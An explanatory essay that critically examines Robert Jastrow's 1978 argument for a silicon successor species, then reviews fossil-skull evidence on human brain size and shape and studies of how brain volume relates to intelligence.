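# Whether a fixed human brain size limits human intelligence and makes a successor species likely

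## Robert Jastrow's 1978 argument for a silicon successor

The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Whether that growth has ended, and whether its end limits human intelligence, are questions for biology. Some writers have gone further and concluded that a successor species, a new kind of intelligent being, will take humanity's place. Such a species need not descend from humans or wipe them out.

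In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay printed in Time magazine in 1978, the American astronomer Robert Jastrow argued that the human brain stopped growing long ago and that a skull of fixed size can hold only so much. He predicted that the next intelligent species would probably be made of silicon, the material of computer chips. The essay was part of a 15-page special section called "The Computer Society". In the same issue, Time welcomed a PDP-11/34 minicomputer as its "newest staff member".

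Jastrow (1925–2008) was a physicist. According to *Robert Jastrow*, an obituary in Physics Today (Arking, 2008), he earned his doctorate at Columbia in 1948, wrote a short and much-noticed paper on the forces between nuclear particles, and joined the new space agency NASA in 1958. He founded its Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York in 1961 and ran it for twenty years. In a tribute in NASA GISS's *Dr. Robert Jastrow, 1925-2008* (2008), James Hansen, the next director, credited him with more than 100 appearances on CBS television. The essay is therefore popular writing by a physicist who worked with computers every day and had no training in biology. That is no reason to dismiss it, but the biological half is only a few sentences long and contains no measurement other than a date.

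### The argument in six steps

Jastrow did not number his claims, and he started with the computers. Put in logical order, the argument in the Time essay goes like this:

1. The human brain has kept its size, "at least in gross size", for the past 100,000 years.
2. A skull of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information and wiring.
3. Human evolution is therefore nearly finished.
4. Computer intelligence is growing very fast, with no natural limit in sight.
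5. The history of life leads us to expect a new species that will surpass humans, as humans surpassed their extinct predecessor *Homo erectus*.
6. That species is more likely to be made of silicon than of flesh and blood.

Jastrow qualified his biological claim once, allowing that the organization of the brain may have improved during those 100,000 years. This concession weakens his argument more than he seems to have noticed. If a brain can get better at thinking while staying the same size, then a constant size (step 1) is poor evidence that human evolution is nearly over (step 3). The argument therefore depends on step 2, the claim about how much wiring will fit.

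Step 2 is right that a brain of fixed size has a limited capacity. But some of that capacity may be unused, and it may be possible to fit more into the same space. Jastrow's own account of computers is largely about the second possibility. Vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to chips, and each change packed more computing into the same space. Perhaps nerve cells cannot shrink in the same way, or perhaps the brain already uses its space about as well as living tissue can. Jastrow argued for neither of these claims, though either would rescue the step.

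The word "fixed" also blurs the difference between a skull that has not grown for 100,000 years and one that cannot grow. Size might have stayed level because of a physical limit, such as the width of the mother's pelvis, or only because people with slightly larger heads left no more children than anyone else. In the second case, skulls could still grow if circumstances changed.

Steps 3 and 5 fit together awkwardly, because Jastrow needed human evolution to be almost over and the evolution of intelligence to be still on its way up. He reconciled the two by letting the trend continue in another material. Only a "carbon-chemistry chauvinist", he wrote, would insist that the new species must be our flesh-and-blood descendants, with brains in "fragile shells of bone". He gave a better reason that same year in an interview with Penthouse, parts of which appear in Afflictor's *I Say That Computers,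 As We Call Them, Are A Newly Emerging Form Of Life*. A silicon structure, he said, resists damage, is "essentially immortal" and "can be extended to an arbitrarily large brain size". The skull's limit on brain size matters here because it explains why Jastrow expected the successor to be silicon rather than flesh.

Jastrow also supported step 6 with an argument from astronomy. He reasoned that most planets are billions of years older than the Earth, so life on them must long ago have passed the stage that humans are now reaching and is unlikely to look human. He openly assumed that life is common in the cosmos. Nobody has yet found any beyond the Earth, so this argument adds very little evidence for step 6.

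In the first half of the essay, Jastrow also complains of a "wiring defect", unrelated to brain size, that keeps people from taking in several streams of information at once and acting on them quickly. He says an overloaded brain "freezes up" because it evolved when life was slower. If he was right, even doubling the brain's tissue might not help at all, because the larger brain could have the same bottleneck.

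### What Jastrow forecast, and for when

Jastrow based the dates in his essay on the growth of computing power, which he wrote had increased tenfold every eight years since 1946. That rate is equivalent to doubling about every two years and five months, or a ten-thousandfold gain between 1946 and 1978. He expected a fifth generation of machines in the 1980s and, in the 1990s, a sixth whose compactness and reasoning power would "begin to match that of the human brain".

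In the Penthouse interview, Jastrow gave a slightly different growth rate for computing power, tenfold every seven years from 1950 instead of every eight. Over fifty years, tenfold growth every eight years multiplies computing power by about 1.8 million, while tenfold growth every seven years multiplies it by about 14 million. More important, predicting when machines will catch up with the brain also requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does, and the essay doesn't give one.

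Jastrow also took a generous view of the computers of his day. The best of them, he wrote, could follow an argument, write pleasing poetry, and carry on "somewhat distracted conversations" so well that their human partners were fooled. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, wrote that same year from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory that computers were "still much stupider than people in most areas", though he too was eager for thinking machines. Jastrow's main example was a checkers program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel, which learned quickly once Samuel had "programmed in the will to win". The word "will" is an exaggeration, since by Jastrow's own description Samuel made the computers work out more moves in advance when they were losing.

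By the end of the 1990s, no machine could reason as broadly as a person. The missed date does not refute Jastrow's argument, because a forecast can be right about the direction of change but wrong about the timing. The machines of the 2020s need a separate assessment.

Jastrow took his description of the period after the machines caught up from John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College and a pioneer of computing. Kemeny foresaw a union of two living species, in which people would supply the computers with electricity and spare parts and help them reproduce, and the computers would look after people's social and economic needs. Jastrow accepted this as a stage but added that "the partnership will not last very long."

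A few lines after suggesting that the wait will not be very long, the essay says the new species will take "about a million years" to evolve, a figure Jastrow drew from the history of life. This fits badly with the rest of his argument. The pace of past evolution depends on how fast animals breed and mutate, and a silicon species would do neither. The computer trend can't be extended that far either, because a million years at Jastrow's rate would contain 125,000 successive tenfold gains. He seems to have used one timescale for the machines and another for the species, without explaining how the machines would get from the first to the second.

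### *The Enchanted Loom* and after

Three years later Jastrow expanded the argument into a book, *The Enchanted Loom* (1981). Kirkus Reviews called it the third part of a trilogy that had begun with popular astronomy, and wished for "more facts and less fancy". The book presents the history of life, from the first cells onward, as a long progression toward intelligence, with the computer as the next stage. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who rejected that reading of the fossils, quoted its central claim in The New York Review of Books in April 1982, that the history of life shows "a seemingly inexorable trend toward greater intelligence in the higher animals". The book turned step 5, which in the essay had been a remark about the past, into something close to a law.

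In *The Enchanted Loom*, Jastrow also changed his account of what the successor might be. In the 1983 edition, he described how the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, had grown over the older parts that govern instinct, and he predicted that a "still newer and greater brain" would one day join the cortex and work with it. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage quoted by Roszak (2000) in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, a critical history of high-tech enthusiasm, Jastrow imagined a bold scientist transferring the contents of his mind into a computer and living on there, free of "the weakness of the mortal flesh".

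Jastrow used the language of succession for three quite different futures. A separate species of machine could push humans aside. A new brain that works alongside the old one would extend human abilities, and a human mind copied into silicon might still count as human. It is therefore worth asking who is being succeeded in any version of the argument.

Roszak also quotes a later, much simpler version of the argument, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave to Wired magazine in 1995. Vinge said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is "only a small leap" to machines that are smarter, and that this would end "the human race within the animal kingdom". His reasoning there assumes only that machines reach the human level and then pass it, without relying on the skull, the 100,000 years or the trend in the fossils.

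### Some terms for testing the argument

Researchers usually measure what Jastrow called "gross size" as **cranial capacity**, the volume inside the braincase in cubic centimetres (cc). They used to do this by filling an empty skull with seed and then pouring the seed into a measuring jug. A typical adult skull today holds about 1,350 cc. The brain is a little smaller than that because fluid and membranes take up some of the space. Cranial capacity doesn't measure how the brain is wired.

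**General intelligence** is what scores on different mental tests have in common. People who know many words also tend to do better at mental arithmetic and shape puzzles, although the tasks look unrelated. **IQ** scores estimate this common element on a scale whose average is set at 100. The scale compares people with one another and has no true zero, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. For the same reason, IQ scores cannot be used to measure how close humans are to an upper limit on intelligence.

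The **standard deviation** (SD) measures how widely a trait varies around its average. For IQ it is 15 points. About two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 44 scores above 130, two SDs above the average.

A **correlation** (r) measures how closely two traits vary together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (perfect agreement). If height and weight correlate at 0.5 in some group, the best guess for someone two SDs taller than average is that they are one SD heavier than average. The square of the correlation, here 0.25, is the share of the variation that the two traits have in common. A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 can therefore be real but of little use for predicting any one person's traits.

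**Natural selection** is the process by which inherited traits become more common when their bearers leave more surviving offspring. Mutation produces variation by chance, but selection is not random. It is also not directed toward intelligence. If a slightly smaller brain needed less food and so let a mouse on a barren island raise one more pup, selection would shrink the brains of the island's mice over generations. The same process enlarges brains when larger ones lead to more surviving offspring.

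### A ceiling and a successor are separate claims

Jastrow's essay draws two conclusions, though it reads as one argument. The first, that human intelligence has a cap, depends on steps 1 to 3. The second, that a more intelligent successor is likely, depends on steps 4 to 6. Either conclusion could be true while the other is false.

A limit on human intelligence would not by itself make a successor species likely. The argument must also explain what would turn a capable machine into a species and why it would take humanity's place. Human running speed surely has an upper limit, set by muscle, bone and lungs. Cars passed it long ago, but nobody regards them as a successor species. Human intelligence could likewise be limited while machines outdo people at one mental task after another and remain equipment that people own and switch off. Machines might also run into limits of their own, in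 which case nothing would follow humans at all.

A successor species could emerge even if human intelligence had no ceiling. Suppose Jastrow was wrong that the skull limits human intelligence, and the average could rise by one standard deviation every thousand years indefinitely. Machines that improved tenfold every eight years could still overtake people because they would be improving faster. Jastrow came close to this point when he wrote that raw human intelligence "is changing slowly, if at all". If human brains can still improve, through natural selection or deliberate genetic change, the more intelligent species could instead be our biological descendants, a possibility Jastrow dismissed.

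## The skull record: has the human brain kept its size and shape?

Skulls can last hundreds of thousands of years, so researchers can use them to check the first step of Jastrow's argument, that the human brain has kept its "gross size" for 100,000 years. He was about right for most of that period, but researchers dispute whether brains became smaller in the last few thousand years. Skulls also preserve the brain's outer shape, which seems to have kept changing during those 100,000 years. This change is relevant to Jastrow's concession that the brain's organization may have improved.

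### What a skull can and cannot show

Anthropologists still sometimes measure cranial capacity by filling the skull with seed. DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) did this for three South African skulls in *Human brains have shrunk*. Other researchers CT-scan the skull and compute the volume of its cavity, or estimate that volume from the skull's external length, breadth and height. For recent people, anatomists can weigh the brain itself, but the weight then has to be converted from grams to cubic centimetres.

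For essentially the same brains, two methods of converting weight to volume give figures about 100 cc apart, a difference close to the size of the shrinkage in dispute. The weights come from some 900 brains, published in 1880 by the German anatomist Theodor Bischoff. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, takes an average of 1,306 grams from that work and divides by the density of brain tissue to get 1,244 cc. DeSilva and colleagues start from 1,299 grams but get 1,350 cc, because their formulas allow for the part of the braincase that the brain does not fill. The discrepancy does not affect Gingerich's conclusions, which depend only on the spread of the weights.

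An endocast is a cast of the inside of the braincase, either physical or made digitally from a scan. A growing brain presses against the skull and leaves its outline there, along with faint traces of its folds and blood vessels. The brain's interior leaves no trace, so two endocasts could match perfectly even if one brain had more nerve cells than the other or connected them differently.

### Did brains shrink 3,000 years ago?

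Anthropologists had reported since the 1930s that modern skulls are smaller than those of the last Ice Age, but they disagreed about when the change happened. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) tried to date it by fitting a change-point model to the capacities of 985 skulls from the last ten million years, beginning with fossil apes. Such a model draws a line through the measurements and identifies the dates at which bending the line improves the fit.

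The fitted line for brain size bent upwards 2.1 million years ago, flattened a little 1.5 million years ago, and turned sharply down about 3,000 years ago (95% confidence interval 5,000 to 1,000 years ago). It then fell fifty times as steeply as it had ever risen, which amounts to a loss of about 11% over 3,000 years. DeSilva and colleagues suggested that people in large societies could manage with smaller brains because they could rely on knowledge stored in records and in other people's heads. They drew a parallel with ants.

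Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected first to the sample. By their count, 578 of the skulls date from the last 100 years, while only 23 date from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the change supposedly happened. Those 23 come from places as far apart as Algeria, England, Mali, China and Kenya. Of the 578 recent skulls, 165 belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers, so they don't help test whether complex societies shrink brains. Another 307 came from the Morton Collection in Philadelphia, with no record of which belonged to farming peoples. Farming and cities also arose at different times on different continents, so a single worldwide date for the change would be surprising even if complex societies did shrink brains.

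They then reanalysed the same data using only the *Homo sapiens* skulls, averaged within 100-year bins. The result was a flat line across 300,000 years with no change point. They also applied a standard significance test for an extra bend, which the 2021 paper had not reported, to the full, unbinned collection. A bend near 3,000 years ago was far from significant (p = 0.62).

Grouping the skulls into bins by century can hide a large difference in average size. Individual skulls vary around their average by roughly 150 cc, so the average of the 578 skulls from the last century has a margin of error of only about 13 cc either way. The original modern average was 1,297 cc and the Pleistocene average is 1,458 cc, a gap of 161 cc, which is far larger than that margin. But when all 578 skulls go into a single bin, the last century becomes one point on the graph, with no more weight than a century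 represented by a single fossil. Single fossils often lie 140 cc above or below the average, so one point that is 161 cc below it hardly stands out.

Counting every skull equally treats 578 skulls, nearly all from two sources, as independent samples of humanity. But counting every century equally discards most of the information about the one period with many skulls. DeSilva and colleagues raised the second objection in their 2023 reply, and proposed giving skulls from well-sampled periods less weight instead of merging them.

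For the reply they also removed the Morton skulls, added some from the critical period, and used a simpler test. Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*, from 300,000 to 11,700 years ago, averaged 1,458 cc in 136 skulls. When they compared all skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago, the later ones were smaller by 159 cc or 117 cc, depending on which average they used for people today. This comparison can show that the two groups differ but not when the change happened, because a slow decline over the whole Holocene would also leave the later group smaller.

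The estimated drop in brain size depends heavily on which modern average is used. The smaller drop of 117 cc uses a 1984 survey by Kenneth Beals and colleagues, which covered 5,288 skulls from 122 populations. In 2012, De Sousa and Cunha gave a higher average, converted from the brain weights of people in their twenties. DeSilva and colleagues prefer the lower average for adults of all ages in the same collection. But brains lose weight in old age while skulls stay the same size, so young adults may be a fairer comparison for a fossil braincase. The table compares four modern averages with the Pleistocene figure of 1,458 cc.

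| Average for recent people | Where it comes from | Fall since the Pleistocene |
|---|---|---|
| 1,304 cc | DeSilva and colleagues, their own sample | 154 cc (10.6%) |
| 1,328 cc | DeSilva and colleagues, weighted by the population of each continent | 130 cc (8.9%) |
| 1,349 cc | Beals and colleagues | 109 cc (7.5%) |
| 1,392 cc | De Sousa and Cunha | 66 cc (4.5%) |

Brain size falls under every choice in the table, but the largest estimate of the fall is more than twice the smallest. DeSilva and colleagues warn that large-bodied European men are over-represented in modern collections. The Pleistocene average could also be wrong. If heavily built male skulls survive burial better than female ones, that average is too high, and part of the apparent shrinkage did not happen.

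Series of skulls from one region give better evidence because the mix of populations changes less. *Human brains have shrunk* cites a study of 718 male skulls from China, in which calculated capacity fell by 7.2% between the Bronze Age and the present. It also lists 19 publications reporting a decrease, with an average of 8.5%, though some reuse earlier data and so are not independent. Even Grabowski, in Liverpool John Moores University's *Study dismisses hypothesized reduction in modern human brain size*, said a reduction was "generally accepted" before his own paper. Smaller bodies explain only some of the decrease. DeSilva and colleagues quote an estimate that the 5 kg drop in body weight since the Pleistocene would reduce brain size by about 22 cc.

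The average brain probably became somewhat smaller after the Ice Age. The date of 3,000 years ago is much less certain, because so few skulls come from the centuries around it.

The two camps agree about the long period before the disputed recent fall. Villmoare and Grabowski found no trend in *Homo sapiens* over 300,000 years, and DeSilva and colleagues found no directional change within the Pleistocene, whether they divided it into equal intervals or by climate stages. If they are right, brain size levelled off some 200,000 years earlier than Jastrow supposed. A recent fall would also contradict him, because it would mean that skull size can change within a few thousand years. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is fixed, although a fall would not prove that it could also rise.

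### Growth over 700,000 years

Gingerich's findings seem at first to contradict both camps. He combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 fossils covering 3.2 million years, and found two long periods of little change and two of directional growth. The later growth period lasted from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, which includes nearly the whole history of *Homo sapiens*.

Much of the conflict disappears once one sees that his series pools several species in the broad lineage leading to modern humans. A line that starts with the smaller brains of 700,000 years ago and ends with *Homo sapiens* will slope upwards even if our own species never changed. He also grouped the fossils into bins of 100,000 years, about the precision with which geologists can date them. His test needs at least five values, but the Pleistocene history of *Homo sapiens* fills only three bins, so his method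 cannot test for a trend within our species alone.

Gingerich himself showed that the result depends on the size of the bins. Without bins, his series mostly looked like stasis, meaning less change than random drift would produce. With 50,000-year bins, the two periods of growth were indistinguishable from random change, and with 200,000-year bins they were directional again. His series also ends with a slight reduction in brain size after the Pleistocene.

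Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) challenge the agreement more seriously in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They separated change within species from differences between species, allowing for body weight and uncertainty about the family tree. Using 285 fossil skulls, they found that brains grew over time within species, and faster in recent species, which they say include *Homo sapiens*. Their model estimates the trend in each species partly from the trends in the others, so the growth in Neanderthals, which was the fastest, may have raised the estimate for *Homo sapiens*. That would reconcile their result with the flat trend that both sides of the shrinkage dispute found. But if the growth in *Homo sapiens* is real, brain size levelled off later than both sides believe, and perhaps not before the end of the Ice Age.

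The most recent study found little support for steady selection towards larger brains. In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) measured landmarks on 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls and tested which of six evolutionary models best fitted the changes. For braincase size in the line leading to *Homo sapiens*, stasis received 83.5% of the support, random drift 16.3% and gradual directional selection 0.1%. These percentages are weak evidence, since the line consists of only six groups of skulls and "stasis" is an odd name for a history in which the braincase plainly grew. The study is consistent with the view that human brains have shrunk, because it found smaller braincases in later and recent *Homo sapiens*.

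### Neanderthals had brains as large as ours

The Neanderthals, who lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago, help test how much brain size matters. DeSilva and colleagues give an average of 1,459 cc for 14 skulls from the last glacial period, almost the same as their figure for Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall 2023) gives an average of 1,415 cc for 25 adults from the whole span of the species, with a range from 1,172 to 1,740 cc. Both averages are larger than any modern average in the table.

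The last time one human species replaced another, when *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals, the newcomers did not have larger brains. Researchers have looked for the explanation in brain shape instead, since a Neanderthal endocast is longer and lower than a modern one. *Homo sapiens* might have had better language or working memory, for example.

In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) tested how much the differences between Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* brains could have affected mental ability. They estimated the volumes of 13 brain regions in living people from the United States and China. In nine of the regions, the two modern samples differed more from each other than Neanderthals reportedly differed from the *Homo sapiens* of their time. Schoenemann and colleagues calculated that the Neanderthal differences would predict a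 gap in mental ability of at most 0.14 standard deviations, or about two points on an IQ scale. The calculation covers only what one can infer from the outside of a brain, and Neanderthals may also have differed from us in ways that leave no mark on a skull.

### A rounder brain in the same space

*The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) compared the shapes of digital endocasts from 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils with those of living people. The oldest fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Their braincases held around 1,400 cc, well within the range of people today, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018). But they were long and low, more like a Neanderthal's. Brains gradually became rounder and reached the modern shape sometime between about 100,000 and 35,000 years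 ago.

Those dates are so far apart mainly because of a gap in the fossils. Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018) reports that four of the 20 skulls are 120,000 to 115,000 years old and that the next ones are no more than 36,000 years old. Only the younger skulls are fully round. How, and how quickly, skull shape changed in the 80,000 years between the two groups is guesswork.

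The finding matters for Jastrow because the shape changed almost entirely within his 100,000 years, while size stayed level. Considering only "gross size" therefore leaves out at least one feature that was still evolving. It is harder to say whether the wiring changed too. The rounding comes mostly from the parietal area, towards the top and back of the head, and the cerebellum, at the base. People use these regions for attention, planning, tool use, balance and language, among much else. In *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, his own account of the study, Neubauer adds that babies are born with rather long heads, and that the round shape develops within a few months around birth, when the brain is laying down many of its connections. The change in adult shape could therefore be a side effect of a change in early wiring. He grants that the functions of these regions did not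 necessarily change.

The rival explanation is that the face changed and the brain fitted itself to the skull. Zollikofer and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, studied fossils from Herto in Ethiopia and found that the endocasts of fossil and modern children are much alike. The difference appears only in adults, as the face and the base of the skull continue to grow, perhaps because early people chewed or breathed differently. If this is right, the brain has hardly evolved in 200,000 years. Neubauer had already objected to such explanations because modern faces and large brains both appeared long before the rounding began. That counters the idea that a small face makes a brain round, but it doesn't explain why the children's endocasts are so similar. If early wiring had changed, we would expect the difference to show in childhood, so the Herto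 evidence seems stronger on this point, although few children's skulls survive from the period.

In *Imaging genomics reveals genetic architecture of the globular human braincase*, Molz, Eising and colleagues (2025) scored the roundness of the braincase in 33,951 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, along a line from the average Neanderthal shape to the average modern human one. They found 28 regions of the genome with variants linked to a higher score. Some of the same genetic influences affect the fine structure of white matter, which connects distant parts of the brain, and others affect the brain's fluid-filled chambers. Roundness had a weak genetic overlap with reading and language skills (a correlation of 0.17) and no significant overlap with general mental performance.

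This counts against the idea that a rounder head by itself makes a person cleverer. It is weaker evidence about the past, because all living people have round brains by Neanderthal standards, and the genes behind today's small differences may not be the ones that changed 100,000 years ago. An earlier study, which Fisher and Gunz (2018) explained to the public in *Frequently asked questions*, looked at Neanderthal DNA directly. It linked two fragments that some living people carry to slightly less rounded brains. In the much larger British sample, Molz and colleagues found associations in the same direction for both fragments, but neither was statistically significant.

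### TKTL1 and the number of nerve cells

We might learn more about the brain's wiring from a difference in a single gene than from any endocast, since such a difference could change the number of nerve cells without changing the skull. The best-known candidate is TKTL1. In nearly all modern humans, its protein differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid, with arginine in place of lysine.

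Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals*, tested the two versions on developing brain tissue. Adding the modern version to the brains of mouse and ferret embryos increased the number of basal radial glia, stem cells that produce many of the nerve cells in the cortex, but adding the Neanderthal version did not. There were also fewer of these stem cells when the team disabled the gene in human fetal tissue, and when they edited the Neanderthal version into brain organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish. They concluded that modern humans probably produce more cortical nerve cells than Neanderthals did, particularly in the frontal lobe.

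Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri challenged this in Science in 2023. They found the supposedly Neanderthal version in the DNA of some living people, so it cannot cleanly separate the two species. Pinson and colleagues replied that they already knew of these rare carriers, who show no obvious abnormality, and that their experimental results remain valid. They left open whether, or how much, the extra stem cells affect the adult brain.

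That open question matters most here. The laboratory effect looks real, but nobody can count a Neanderthal's nerve cells, and some people carry the old version and appear to manage perfectly well, which is a reason to doubt that the difference matters very much. Scanning and testing enough of these carriers would be a better test than any fossil. If the effect lasts into adulthood, TKTL1 would show that a brain can gain cells without needing a larger skull, a possibility Jastrow's second step overlooks.

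### Larger brains in twentieth-century Massachusetts

The most recent part of the skull record comes from brain scans of living people. The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, and later their children and grandchildren. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants Born 1930 to 1970* (DeCarli et al., 2024) compared brain scans of more than 3,000 participants by decade of birth. The space inside the skull averaged 1,236 ml in people born in the 1930s and 1,317 ml in people born in the 1970s (1 ml equals 1 cubic centimetre).

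That is a gain of 81 ml, or 6.6%, in forty years. It equals half to two-thirds of the disputed fall of 159 or 117 cc, and it happened far too fast for natural selection, since forty years is less than two human generations. Even if children inherited brain size perfectly, parents would have needed brains averaging about 50 ml larger than their generation's average, and nothing suggests that Americans with larger brains had so many more children. Better food, fewer childhood infections and healthier pregnancies are much more likely causes.

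Most of the study's participants were white, and they were healthier and better educated than Americans in general, so the trend may not hold for the country, let alone the world. The study compared different people born in different decades and did not track head growth within families. Participants born in the 1930s were also older when scanned. Ageing shrinks the brain but not the skull, so skull volume is the safer measure, but people who were still alive and healthy enough to be scanned may not be typical of their generation.

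If childhood conditions can change the average volume by 81 ml in forty years, they could also have changed it in the past. Early farmers often ate worse than the hunters before them and lived with more disease, so some of the Holocene shrinkage may not have been genetic. Even after the Framingham gain, people born in the 1970s were still well below the 1,458 cc of the Pleistocene skulls. Volumes measured from scans are not strictly comparable with those measured by filling skulls with seed, but these figures suggest that people in the twentieth century were regaining lost volume. The gain therefore doesn't show whether the human skull has an upper size limit.

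## Brain scans, test scores and bird brains: does a larger brain mean more intelligence?

The dispute over whether human brains shrank matters to Jastrow's argument only if smaller brains are less intelligent. Living people provide the most direct evidence, because researchers can both scan their brains and test their intelligence. People with larger brains score slightly higher on average, and brain size is probably part of the cause. But the link is so weak that you can predict very little about someone's score from the size of their brain. Comparisons with other species suggest some reasons the link is weak, since brains of similar size can differ greatly in how many nerve cells they have, where those cells are and how they connect.

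### What scans of living people show

Before magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), researchers had to measure heads from the outside or weigh brains after death. The first MRI study, published in 1991, reported a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and intelligence in 40 college students. If that were right, the two traits would share about a quarter of their variation. Estimates fell as samples grew, to 0.37 in a 2003 review of 858 people and 0.24 in a 2015 review of 8,036. Small studies often overestimate correlations by chance, and journals are more likely to publish the ones that do.

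The largest review so far is *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, by Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022). They pooled 194 samples containing more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and intelligence in healthy people. To see how much the result depended on the analyst's choices, they ran 432 reasonable combinations of choices such as whether to include children or patients, which intelligence tests to accept, and how to weight the studies. The correlation was always positive, ranging from 0.10 to 0.37, and most results were in the 0.20s.

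Two large studies used volunteers from the UK Biobank, and both teams published their analysis plans in advance, so they could not choose the method that gave the most striking result. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) found a correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 people. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.276, using 18,426 people with a brain scan and at least one test score.

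Because the volunteers came from the same pool, differences between populations can't explain the gap between 0.19 and 0.276. The main reason is probably the quality of the tests. Nave and colleagues used one reasoning test with 13 questions and a two-minute limit. When people took it again, their two scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69, so much of each score was luck or a passing state of mind. Such random error weakens any correlation, and the standard correction is to divide by the square root of the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.65, a correlation of 0.19 becomes about 0.24. This correction is slightly too large, because Nave and colleagues averaged the scores of people who had taken the test more than once, which already removed some of the error.

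Cox and colleagues used four tests, covering pattern completion, processing speed, verbal and numerical reasoning, and switching between two sequences. They estimated the general ability common to all four, which removes much of the error in any one test. Members of the team had used only the two-minute test on an earlier batch of the same volunteers, and found a correlation of 0.177.

Cox and colleagues adjusted mainly for age and sex, while Nave and colleagues also adjusted for height, social position and ancestry. Taller people have larger brains and slightly higher test scores on average, so adjusting for height lowers the correlation between brain size and scores. Whether this makes the estimate more accurate depends on why the three traits are related. If good childhood nutrition raises each of them separately, the adjustment removes a false link between brain size and scores. But if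 the same growth genes make both the body and the brain larger, it may also remove part of a real link.

The review by Pietschnig and colleagues generally supports the explanation from test quality. Samples with excellent tests gave a correlation of 0.31, and those with merely good tests gave 0.19. Seven samples with the poorest tests did not fit this pattern, at 0.33, but they included only 563 people. A correlation is also harder to see in groups whose members are unusually alike, such as university students, who nearly all score well. Correcting for this raised the review's estimate for healthy people from 0.24 to 0.29.

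Pietschnig and colleagues nevertheless regard their estimate as an upper limit, because published correlations were somewhat higher than unpublished ones (0.25 against 0.21). That seems too strong, because the preregistered study by Cox and colleagues was much less exposed to publication bias and found a correlation of 0.276. Pietschnig's review also counted 30 of its 454 results as zero because the original researchers had reported only that they were not significant, which lowers the average slightly.

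The disagreement is partly about which correlation to estimate. Brain size correlates at about 0.2 to 0.25 with a person's test score, and probably at closer to 0.3 with the ability the test is meant to measure. The estimates are not fully independent, because participants with complete data in the study by Cox and colleagues make up about 30% of the people in the later review.

A correlation of 0.24 means that brain size and test scores share about 6% of their variation. If you picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The exceptions can be extreme. The novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain reportedly weighed just over 2,000 grams. The brain of Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, reportedly weighed only about half as much, although France died at 80 and his brain had probably shrunk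 with age.

### Does brain size cause the difference in scores?

Brain size and test scores could be correlated among unrelated people even if larger brains don't raise scores. Wealthy parents might feed their children better, which helps their heads grow, and also send them to better schools, which raises their scores. One way to test this is to compare siblings, who share parents, ancestry and usually a home. If family circumstances explained the whole correlation, the sibling with the larger brain would be no more likely to have the higher score.

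Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, made this comparison in 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study. The sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. They found a similar correlation of 0.19 in 2,698 people from Minnesota, using head circumference instead of a scan.

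Earlier sibling studies that used brain scans had found no such tendency, but each had fewer than 100 people. With 50 pairs of siblings, a measured correlation typically differs from the true value by about 0.14. A study of that size would usually fail to distinguish 0.18 from zero, so those results are not strong evidence against the new result. A much larger study, of nearly 29,000 children aged four and seven, had already found a link within families between head circumference and IQ, 57% as strong as the link between families. But some of the children may have matured faster than their siblings, which could raise both measurements at that age.

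The sibling comparison also addresses a less obvious explanation. Lee and Morris (2025) point out that intelligent people might tend to marry people with large brains. Their children would inherit genes for both traits, and after some generations the two would go together in the population even if neither affected the other. But siblings inherit their parents' genes at random, so a child who gets a parent's gene for a larger brain is no more likely than a brother or sister to get an unrelated gene for higher scores.

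The sibling correlation of 0.18 is lower than the 0.276 that Cox and colleagues found among unrelated people. Both studies reduced measurement error. Taken at face value, the gap suggests that differences between families account for about a third of the correlation among unrelated people. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tests and people from different countries.

Siblings can also differ for reasons unrelated to their genes. One twin may get less nourishment in the womb, or one child may have a serious illness in infancy. Either could limit head growth and separately lower intelligence. To account for such cases, researchers have looked at genes, because a child's illness cannot change the DNA it was born with.

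If larger brains cause higher intelligence, then nearly all genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also raise test scores. But we would expect many variants that raise scores to have no effect on brain size, because they could work in other ways, for example by improving the connections between nerve cells.

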